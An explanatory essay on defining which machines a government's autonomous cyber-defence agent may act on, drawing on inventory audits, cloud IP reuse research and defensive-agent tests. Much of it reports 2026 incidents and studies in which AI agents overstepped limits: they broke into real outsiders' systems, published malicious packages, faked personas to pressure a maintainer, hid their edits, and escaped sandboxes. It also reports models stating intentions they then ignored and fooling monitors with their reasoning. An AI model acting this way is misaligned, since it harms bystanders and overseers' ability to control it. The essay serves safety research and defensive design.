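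FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies, sets the relevant rules for those services. It used to start from the definition in Circular A-130. In 2025 it began letting providers use a different test "in place of a traditional FedRAMP Boundary" (*20x Minimum Assessment Scope*, 2025). The current version, which FedRAMP launched in June, is in *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026). It already applies to companies seeking the newer of FedRAMP's two types of certification, and other companies must start moving to it in January 2027.

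Under the current test, a provider must include every resource that is likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A disk that holds an agency's mail is in scope. So is the provider's login system, even if no mail passes through it, because an intruder there could open the mailboxes. Software that the provider supplies for an agency to run on its own machines is outside FedRAMP. If the service depends on another company's component that isn't entirely in scope, the provider must document why it uses the component and how it limits the risk.

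A program would struggle to apply the word "likely", which FedRAMP (2026) defines as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context". The provider reduces this problem by making the judgement beforehand and writing down the result. The larger difficulty is that FedRAMP's scope defines what an assessor must examine, not what an agent may change. The provider's login system has to be in scope because so much depends on it, and for the same reason an agency's agent shouldn't be allowed to alter it. The provider also determines the scope, whereas an agency's authority to change anything comes from its contract.

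FedRAMP also defines a kind of evidence called deterministic telemetry, which consists of verifiable facts collected directly from an authoritative source and excludes inferences and the output of generative AI. The same exclusion should apply to a scope list. If an agent could add a machine because it had concluded that the machine was probably the ministry's, the list would no longer limit the agent.

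### How complete government inventories are

A government has to know what machines it has before it can write a scope list. In October 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of American civilian agencies' networks, made this compulsory for those agencies in a directive, *BOD 23-01*. Since April 2023, they have had to search their networks automatically for machines every seven days and start a new check of those machines for known weaknesses every fourteen. The directive covers rented virtual machines, laptops that staff take home and systems that contractors run for an agency.

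The directive's inventory requirement leaves out containers, which are packages of software that may run for only a few minutes, and ready-made services that another company manages. An agency could therefore comply fully and still have no record of its rented email service. In its guidance on the directive, CISA (2022) counts employees' own devices if the agency allows them on its network. Including them makes sense for finding weaknesses, but an agent that used the inventory as its scope list might wipe an employee's personal phone.

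Recent audits suggest that the inventories have serious gaps. The US Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that the department had assigned about 95% of its network to a boundary, but that many of the unassigned systems were servers with significant or critical functions. The department disagreed with all 19 recommendations, and replied to the one on inventories that nobody had shown a systemic deficiency.

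The machines missing from the inventory include some of the most important servers, so the 95% figure is less reassuring than it would be if they were a random sample. An agent restricted to a list based on this inventory would need a person's approval before defending those servers, even at night. If the department instead gave the agent permission for everything on its network, the agent would lack the information to determine which servers it could safely switch off.

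*Cyber Security of Government Networks and Systems* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025) reports that neither of the two agencies that protect Canada's federal networks had a complete inventory. By September 2024, one of them had put its sensors on about 770,000 devices, and the report describes the number of other devices as unknown. A project to produce a full inventory began in 2017 with a deadline of September 2024, but officials told the auditors that it would need until at least 2027.

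The same audit shows that a government may also be unsure which organisations to include. Of Canada's 204 federal organisations, 119 don't have to use the central cyber security services. When the auditors asked 13 of these organisations why they weren't using the services, one concern was that using them could look like a threat to the independence of Crown corporations, which are state-owned companies. A better inventory wouldn't settle whether those companies' machines count as the state's own.

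Some inventories list equipment that may no longer be in use. *Telecommunications* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how six departments had looked for equipment from certain Chinese companies. In 2019, the Department of Defense had counted more than 1,000 cameras and recorders from those companies that weren't connected to its network. Six years later, officials didn't know whether they were still in use, though one thought the department had probably replaced most of them. The Department of Energy's network scan found one suspect device in December 2025, and officials said the scan might have misidentified it.

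Smaller bodies have similar problems. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should More Effectively Manage and Secure Its Inventory* (2026) reported that 677 laptops sat in storage for eight months before anyone recorded them, and that former employees still had a few others. NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) called the US National Archives' hardware records inaccurate and unreliable. GAO (2024) found that nine agencies expected to miss a legal deadline for listing their internet-connected devices, such as smart sensors.

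Most of these errors are omissions. If a machine is missing from the list, the agent leaves it alone until a person steps in, which may harm the government but doesn't harm anyone else. The limit is supposed to prevent the opposite error, in which the list includes a machine that now belongs to someone else. These audits provide little evidence of how common that error is, because the auditors were mainly looking for the government's own equipment.

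### Five ways to recognise a machine

Even with a perfect inventory, the agent has to match each machine it encounters to an entry. It could check five kinds of identifier.

| Identifier | What a match suggests | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The machine is at a listed point on the network | The provider gives the address to another customer, or many machines share it |
| Domain name | Whoever manages the ministry's names pointed one at this machine | The name still points there after the ministry has given up the server |
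| Certificate | The machine holds a secret key that goes with the ministry's name | Somebody copies the key, or uses a leftover name to get a new certificate |
| Cloud account | The machine belongs to the ministry's account with the provider | Staff rent servers on other accounts, or a contractor keeps several clients' servers on one |
| Installed software | The ministry's security software is running on the machine | Some of the ministry's machines don't have it, and some that have left the ministry still do |

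The first three often fail together. A company that issues certificates usually checks only that the applicant controls the name at that moment. If the ministry gives up a server but forgets to remove the name that points to it, the next tenant may be able to get a valid certificate in the ministry's name. Because of that one forgotten record, the address, name and certificate would all match the list even though the server is no longer the ministry's.

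For a rented server, the cloud account is usually the best identifier. The provider knows which customer is renting the machine now, and the agent can query the provider's control system just before acting. This doesn't help with an office laptop, or with a server that a department rented on somebody's credit card.

Installed software works well for machines that the ministry manages directly. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested several defensive agents on a practice network of 37 virtual machines. The agents could only switch a machine off or disconnect it from other parts of the network, and they had to specify the machine by the identifier of the monitoring software installed on it.

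An agent with this design can't give those commands to someone else's machine, because the owner has never installed the software. It also can't give them to a machine on its own network if the software is missing. The researchers left the software off one machine and started the attack there, so the agents could never completely remove the attacker.

The experiment also shows how much harm an agent can do while staying within its limit. Nyberg and colleagues scored each run on the combined damage from the attack and disruption from the defence, with higher scores being worse. With simulated staff at work and an attacker that explored widely, doing nothing scored about 10,900 on average. The best agent scored 8,600, while the human operators, of whom there were only five in the whole study, averaged 2,900. When the attacker took a more direct route, doing nothing scored 2,900 and the best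 agent scored 5,800, mostly because it reacted to false alarms. The agent had permission to switch off every machine that it shut down unnecessarily.

### Cloud addresses that change hands

IP addresses are the identifier an agent will most often have, since they appear in almost every log. In the cloud they are unusually short-lived, because providers reassign them from one tenant to the next. *Cloud Squatting*, a plain-language account by one of the researchers who studied the problem, explains that it arises when an organisation gives up a server but leaves references to its address in place.

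The main measurement comes from *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022). The researchers rented servers from Amazon for short periods, recorded the traffic that arrived, and looked for traffic meant for earlier tenants. In 101 days from March 2021, they rented more than 3 million servers and received 1.5 million different addresses, about 56% of the available pool. The servers received more than 5 million messages from other cloud services, some containing financial transactions or people's locations. The researchers also found 5,446 domain names that leftover settings made exploitable, including 105 of the 10,000 most popular.

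At least one case seems to have involved a government. Analytics India Magazine quotes a researcher who said others "could pretend to be an HHS service" (HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services).

The study didn't examine scope lists, so it doesn't show what share of a ministry's entries would be out of date. But leftover domain names and leftover scope-list entries have the same cause, which is that nobody removes an address after its server is gone. If thousands of organisations make this mistake with their public websites, where customers might notice, they probably also make it in internal lists that nobody looks at.

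A wrong entry can harm the ministry as well as a stranger. If the agent tries to log in to a server wrongly listed as the ministry's, it may send an administrator's password to the new tenant. An attacker could try to arrange this by renting servers until one came with the right address, much as the researchers did. Pauley and colleagues (2025) therefore modelled how customers rent and release servers, and used the model to design a way of assigning addresses that makes it harder for one attacker to collect them quickly.

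A ministry can also avoid much of the problem by asking its provider for a reserved block of addresses, one of the remedies the 2022 researchers suggested. When one of the ministry's servers is shut down, its address goes to another of them. An outdated entry could still lead the agent to isolate the wrong machine, but that machine would at least be the ministry's.

### An invented list of 50,000 addresses

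An invented example shows how a small error rate adds up. Suppose a government's scope list has 50,000 addresses, and since the last update providers have reassigned 1% of them, or 500, to other customers. The agent takes 2,000 actions a day, spread evenly over the list. On average, 1% of those actions hit a reassigned address:

2,000 × 0.01 = 20 strangers' machines a day

That is more than 7,000 actions a year, even with a list that is 99% correct. Not all of them would do damage, and some might fail because the agent's password doesn't work on an outsider's machine. But if even one in ten succeeded, the government would be interfering with two machines belonging to outsiders every day.

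More frequent updates would help a lot. If the 500 reassignments had built up steadily over a week, the longest CISA allows between searches, a daily update would leave at most about 70 wrong entries at any time, and the agent would hit about three strangers' machines a day instead of 20.

So far, the list gives the agent only two answers, "inside" and "outside". A third answer, "unknown", would send the case to a person. The agent could use it when two identifiers disagree, when an entry has expired or when the cloud provider doesn't reply. If 5% of the 2,000 cases are unknown, people face:

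2,000 × 0.05 = 100 decisions a day

This is one decision about every 14 minutes, day and night. At ten minutes each, the decisions would take nearly 17 hours a day, so the government would need at least two people working full shifts just to answer the agent's queries.

How many strangers this protects depends on which cases the agent calls unknown. If it picked 5% of them at random, it would catch about one of the 20 wrong actions. If its checks were good, the hundred cases might include 18 of the 20, which would leave two mistakes a day. But the agent would be allowed to act on the machines in the other 82 cases, and a tired person who has correctly answered "yes" to most of the questions all night may well approve the 18 wrong actions too.

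The rule also has to specify what happens before the person answers. Silence shouldn't count as permission, although it did in the 2019 NATO design. FedRAMP's definitions handle a similar problem cautiously, by requiring a provider that doesn't know how badly an incident affects customers to assume the worst until it can show otherwise. While the agent waits, it can block the doubtful machine's address at the ministry's own firewall.

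#### When an attacker chooses the cases

The figures of 20 and 100 assume that alarms are spread evenly over the list, but an attacker has good reason to concentrate them on outdated entries. Public records of domain names can reveal which addresses a ministry used to rent. The attacker could trigger alarms on these entries by hijacking the machines that now have those addresses, or by sending traffic that appears to come from them.

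Suppose the attacker produces 200 of the day's 2,000 cases in this way. Without the third answer, the agent acts on strangers' machines in all 200 of them and in 1% of the other 1,800:

200 + 18 = 218 strangers' machines a day

With the third answer, and assuming that the agent recognises all 200 as doubtful, people have to decide those as well as 5% of the others:

200 + 90 = 290 decisions a day

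The government's staff now have about five minutes for each case. The attacker benefits either way, since either the government harms bystanders or its staff are too busy to notice the real intrusion. Staff under pressure can also harm bystanders if they start approving cases without checking them.

A ministry can reduce this risk by grouping doubtful cases with the same cause, so that one person can decide on all 200 together. A sudden rise in "unknown" answers should raise an alarm, and the agent can fall back on firewall blocks until someone has investigated.

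### Enforcing the limit outside the model

The simplest way to give a language model its limit is to include the scope list in its instructions. But the model may misread an instruction, or an attacker may cause it to ignore one, so it is safer to put ordinary software between the model and the network. This software applies the same check to every action the model proposes, regardless of the model's reasoning, and refuses any action outside the limit.

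*PocketAgents* gives the most detailed recent test of this arrangement. Each agent has a file listing the actions it may request. The agent can search the network's records but can't change them, and it must finish with a report in a fixed format. Before any action takes place, the software checks that the report has the required fields and that the requested action is on the list. The design also includes a check that the target appeared in the records the agent searched, but in the trials the researchers checked this only after each run.

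The researchers tested two agents against a simulated attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. One agent looked for command servers and the other for data leaving the network. Both could request only one action, a network block. The researchers planned 36 runs with six language models, but the model providers rejected the requests for three of the models because of outdated names and settings, which left 18 runs.

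| Result | Runs | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid block | 13 | Held one machine and took no files |
| Malformed report | 4 | Infected seven machines and took four files |
| Decision not to act | 1 | Infected seven machines and took four files |

The valid blocks came between 26 and 76 seconds after the software first consulted the model. In one run, a single outside address carried both harmless monitoring traffic and the attacker's commands, on different ports (numbered channels at an address). The agent identified the port carrying the attacker's commands, so the block didn't affect the monitoring traffic. A scope list that recorded only addresses couldn't have been used to separate the two.

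With a strict check, a malformed report can let an attack succeed. In three runs, GPT-4o mini wrote an analysis in ordinary prose and never produced the report. In a fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight properly formatted reports while it was working but left the report out of its final answer. The software refused to act all four times, and the attack succeeded. GPT-5.2 produced a valid report in all six of its runs, so this problem probably matters less with newer models. A ministry could also treat a malformed report as another kind of "unknown" and call a person.

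The check on targets would stop an agent from inventing an address, but an address in the network's records may belong to anybody, because an attacker can get almost any address into them by sending traffic that seems to come from it. To enforce a limit based on consent or territory, the software would also need to check the target against the scope list, which is hard to keep current.

#### What 18 runs can show

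A test this small can show that the parts work together. A model's conclusion passed through the checks, changed the network and stopped the attack. When a run failed, the records showed at which step, which is useful to engineers because a malformed report and a mistaken decision need different repairs.

The software can refuse an action that isn't on the list, but no agent requested one in any of the 18 runs, so the test isn't evidence that the software would stop an agent from exceeding its authority. The agents had only one permitted action, so they never had to choose between a mild response and a drastic one. Every run contained a real attack, so the test can't show how often an agent would block something harmless on an ordinary day.

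Thirteen blocks are also too few to rule out frequent mistakes, even though all of them hit the attacker's server. An agent that chose the wrong target one time in five would still get 13 right in a row about 5.5% of the time (0.8^13). It would take about 300 correct blocks without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, and in the invented example a 1% error rate was enough to hit 20 strangers' machines a day. The evidence is weaker still because these calculations treat the runs as independent, when they all repeated the same attack.

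Running the same test three hundred more times wouldn't show whether the software can tell the ministry's machines from other people's, because a network block takes effect on the defender's side. A better test would let the agent isolate and repair machines, and would hide some strangers' machines among the ministry's. One might have an address that the ministry gave up last week, and another might be a laptop that a former employee kept and later sold. The researchers could count how often the software let the agent act on the strangers' machines.

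## Whether AI agents stay within the limit they are given

In the small ransomware test, no agent requested an action that was off its list. During 2026, however, agents built on leading AI models went outside their limits several times, and the organisations running them published unusually detailed accounts. The main incidents happened in tests of hacking skill, where the agents were trying to break into something. But they still had to decide whether they were allowed to act on a machine they had just found, as an autonomous defensive agent constantly must.

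The agents failed in different ways. In some cases nobody had told the agent where the limit was, in others the agent wrongly concluded that a machine was inside it, and in others the agent recognised the limit and carried on.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide secret information, the flag, on a practice network, and the agent has to break in and find it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in July. In six of them, Claude models had reached the real internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a seventh run in September, which brought the total to four incidents. In each run, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours.

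All the prompts stated that the agent had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the practice network had left it with access. None of the prompts specified which systems the agent was allowed to act on.

| Model | Runs | What its reasoning took the target to be | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded users' records and, in the worst run, deleted an account | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
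| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Part of a simulated internet | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | 1 | Practice machines for other contestants | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's data | The model used up its computing allowance |

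### A company with the right name

The testers had invented a company for Opus 4.7 to attack, and a real company happened to have almost the same name. The model spent most of the run attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the invented company and found the real company's website. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the site and its users were real, but it treated the site as in scope because the name matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

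Anthropic later stopped the recorded run at various points and questioned the model. In 89% of its answers the model identified the company as a real business, and in 75% it claimed to be authorised. When asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that it had no authorisation. In replays of the key moments, the model questioned unprompted who owned the site, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of its reasoning.

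The researchers also replayed the run with one piece of information added, to see what would have stopped the attack.

| Information added | Replays in which the model acted on the real company's system | Replays in which it did more than read pages or data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
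| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Since the model already knew the company was real, more proof unsurprisingly made almost no difference. Clues that it lacked authorisation cut its activity by about two thirds, and most of what remained was reading, some of it on public pages. A direct prohibition stopped the activity altogether. The main problem for this model therefore seems to have been the lack of a limit.

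A defensive agent could easily make the same mistake. If the ministry told its agent to protect "the ministry's systems" and left it to work out which those were, the agent might include a supplier's server because the server had the ministry's name in its address and accepted the agent's connection. The agent can easily check whether it can reach a machine, but that doesn't show that the machine belongs to the ministry, since the hijacked router in country C is reachable too.

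### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, so the company thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that, of the three models then known to be involved, only the newest had stopped by itself.

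Two sets of experiments had changed Anthropic's view. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning leaned towards whatever let them continue. It also regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

In the first incident, Mythos 5 decided to find the flag by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then decided that the registry was probably simulated. The researchers took each response the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed it, without the surrounding history, to fresh copies of the same model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged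 only 1% to come from real systems.

The researchers then added stronger signs of a real system to the recorded run, just as the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. A single line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped the model from uploading the package by the route it had planned. In 22% of those replays, it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

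The other experiments concerned the internal research model, whose decision to stop had seemed encouraging. Its assigned target had shut down automatically partway through the run, so it scanned about 9,000 targets for a replacement. It misidentified some neighbouring machines as belonging to other contestants and broke into one. It later found that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise and ended the attack. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

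If every ten actions carried the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued for much longer. A defensive agent that isolated the wrong machines for 120 actions could cut off a hospital before it stopped.

The model's stated intentions were also a poor guide to its actions. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing its plans.

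These results make it hard to tell whether an agent misread a limit or ignored it. The internal research model may have made an honest mistake about its neighbours, at least at first, but it is harder to be sure of that with Mythos 5. Anthropic examined the models' internal workings for signs of unspoken doubt and found some in Mythos 5, though it regards them as weak evidence. In both cases, whoever writes the limit faces a similar problem, because a rule that depends on the agent's own finding of fact, such as "this machine is ours", can fail if the agent has a reason to reach one answer.

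### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains clearer examples of agents that recognised a limit and continued. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking problems. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in many cases, to stop them communicating with one another. They got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. Most already had the correct flag but wrongly thought the scoring also checked how they had obtained it.

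One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but continued in order to get the solution. Other agents read the same message board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". A limit that only some agents in the same test respected is weak protection if a government runs thousands of agents.

Another agent did stop, because it correctly recognised that its task didn't cover Hugging Face's real systems. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no power to give it.

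A better scope list would help with that last failure. It can also specify who may add to it, so that the ministry's agent ignores permission from other agents, just as it should refuse orders from the hijacked laptop.

### The British test and its replay

Between 25 and 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran seven models through hacking exercises on two practice networks. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people and organisations, which agents took in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs.

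In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to its technical report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that no solution existed within the intended scope. The original incident therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have respected a stated limit.

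In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack without an internet connection to find out what would have changed the model's behaviour. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary so that they don't run out of memory. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program supplied realistic responses. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was in scope and would harm anyone.

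With about four additions, the model more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Even the lower figure would be too high for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, though few of those would involve a temptation this strong. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an operator would normally state the limit in the instructions, where the model might give it more weight than in a summary. Still, one explicit prohibition was far more effective than 16 facts from which the model could have inferred it.

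Other models behaved inconsistently too. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of them frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all Anthropic's. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all, perhaps partly because it more often considered in its reasoning that someone might be testing its conduct. An agent that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

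### Repeating the test with a stated scope

Anthropic built an imitation of these exercises in which the instructions did state a scope, but the only solution lay outside it. An automated tester simulated the surrounding internet. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
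|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two models that followed Mythos 5, did much better than it but worse than the older Opus 4.7. The improvement since Mythos 5 therefore looks partly like a recovery from one unusually bad model.

These percentages are probably higher than the same models would produce in ordinary use, because the automated tester was designed to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also correctly described at least some of the situation as fake, so the results don't by themselves show a willingness to cause real harm. But in the July incidents Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion about the real internet, so that belief does little to excuse harmful behaviour by a model that can't reliably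 tell a simulation from the real thing.

### What a better definition would cure

| Failure | Clearest example | What a better definition would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated a limit | Opus 4.7 and the company with the matching name | Prevent most such cases, as long as the agent keeps the limit in view |
| The agent misread the limit | The internal research model and its neighbours | Prevent confusion about which machines are inside, but not false beliefs about whether the limit applies |
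| The agent knew the limit and crossed it | The OpenAI agent that called its own attack unauthorised | Little by itself, though a separate program could use the definition to check the agent's actions |

A missing limit is the easiest of these problems to fix. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that every prompt in the company's hacking tests should now state which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope. Anthropic asks outside testers to do the same when they use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

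It also recommends that testers phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The difference matters for any rule about a state's own networks, because a claim can become false when a network changes. Suppose the ministry told its agent, "You are connected only to the ministry's systems." If a technician later linked the network to a contractor's, the agent could reasonably treat the contractor's machines as the ministry's. An instruction to act only on listed machines would still apply after the change.

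Stating the limit once may not be enough. Anthropic took the recorded Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. The other two models examined in depth showed the same pattern. An agent responding to an intrusion may take hundreds of turns after reading its instructions, so a limit stated only in those instructions could have much less effect by the time the attack is at its worst. Ordinary software that checks each action against a list of the systems in scope doesn't have this weakness.

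A precise list of permitted machines would also have prevented some of the misreadings. The internal research model attacked its neighbours because it guessed that they belonged to the exercise, and with a list it wouldn't have had to guess. A list might not have stopped Mythos 5, which decided that the entire internet was fake, in which case no limit on real machines would apply. A defensive agent might similarly conclude that an alarm was part of a drill, or that an emergency had suspended the usual rules. Whoever defines the limit can guard against this by writing that it also applies in drills and emergencies, but they have to anticipate each excuse.

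Clearer wording is unlikely to help much when an agent knows the limit and crosses it anyway. Training may help more. Anthropic has built practice tasks that cannot be completed legitimately and that reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them, and released the version without them because staff found it more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of the model more of these tasks. The copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5.

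#### A working way to stop

Several of these agents had no good way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to do so was broken. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's machine. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 test problems had never been answered correctly by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

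Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. A defensive agent will often be in a comparable position. The attacker may keep coming back when the ministry's agent has no options left except on machines it may not touch. Its instructions should make it acceptable to stop once it has done all it is permitted to do, even if the attack continues, and it needs a way to hand over to a person at any hour.

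#### Giving a second program the same limit

Another safeguard is a monitor, a second program that watches the agent and can block its actions. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the recorded runs. The monitor would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The last figure may be low because that run looked like a normal exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow.

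The monitor also lacked information about which machines were in the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to include the scope in what they give monitors. A precise definition of the scope can therefore help even when an agent ignores it, because the monitor can check the agent's actions against it.

The monitor should probably not rely on the agent's explanations. A different monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning mentioned a simulation and the monitor concluded that nothing was wrong. In another incident the reasoning helped, since the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if the model hadn't written down the harm it was causing. But a monitor can check whether a machine is on a list without knowing the agent's motives.

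### Attack exercises with the safeguards off

A reasonable objection is that these cases have little to do with defence. The testers told the agents to break into things, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and gave them internet access by accident or on purpose. Agents that then hacked something were doing roughly what they had been set up to do. The software developer Willison (2026) holds the testers responsible in the British case, writing that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies".

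There is good evidence that agents usually stay within their limits or can be made to. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. Anthropic's filters for its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. In many of those runs the agent had no difficult target and no reason to stray, so the search is better evidence that such incidents are rare overall than that they are rare under pressure.

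The objection is weaker for a state's defensive agent than for an office chatbot, because the state may want those filters off. The filters block work such as writing software that exploits a flaw, which defenders also do to test their own systems. Anthropic already gives some partners models with reduced safeguards for defensive work, and Mythos 5 runs without these filters for the partners who have access to it. A government's defenders would be obvious candidates for such access. They might therefore run a model that lacks much the same filters as the models in the July tests did, on a network that unavoidably connects to the outside.

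Agents also tried to cross boundaries when nobody had told them to attack. Anthropic gave its models ordinary tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems, which they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a closed-off working area. The last of these is close to a defensive agent's daily work. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. These results suggest that a task an agent can't finish inside a boundary can lead it to cross that boundary, even when nobody has mentioned hacking, and that developers can train much of this tendency away.

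Mythos 5.1's clean record here is encouraging, but the same model did something severely harmful in a third of the imitation hacking exercises. A government can't assume that a model that stays within a boundary in one kind of work will do so in another. The government would have to test the model on defence itself, with the permissions and instructions the agent would have in service.

### Tests of defending agents

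Tests of defensive agents have so far mostly measured whether the agents stop the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues set language-model defenders against a language-model attacker in three arrangements: a single agent on a machine that the attacker would probably have to pass through; a separate agent on every machine, responsible only for that machine; and one agent with full administrative control over every machine on the network.

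The separate agents had a limit similar to the one-computer limit in the 2019 NATO design. The single administrator agent could apply the same protections across the whole network at once, but its mistakes could also affect the whole network. A government choosing between them would have to decide how far one agent's authority extends, even if everyone agreed on which machines were the state's own.

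The paper lists "scope expansion" among the unexpected behaviour of its agents, alongside attempts to extract other agents' instructions and to look up published solutions. But its scores count the flags the attacker captured or the machines it took over, so a defender that kept the attacker out by interfering with a system outside its limit would have scored as well as one that stayed within it.

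A government choosing between defensive agents on scores like these could pick the one most willing to overstep. To avoid that, the test would need to include machines that are off limits but useful to the defender, such as a supplier's server through which the attacker keeps returning. It would also need some attacks that the agent can't stop with its permitted actions, because the failures of 2026 mostly began when an agent ran out of legitimate things to try.
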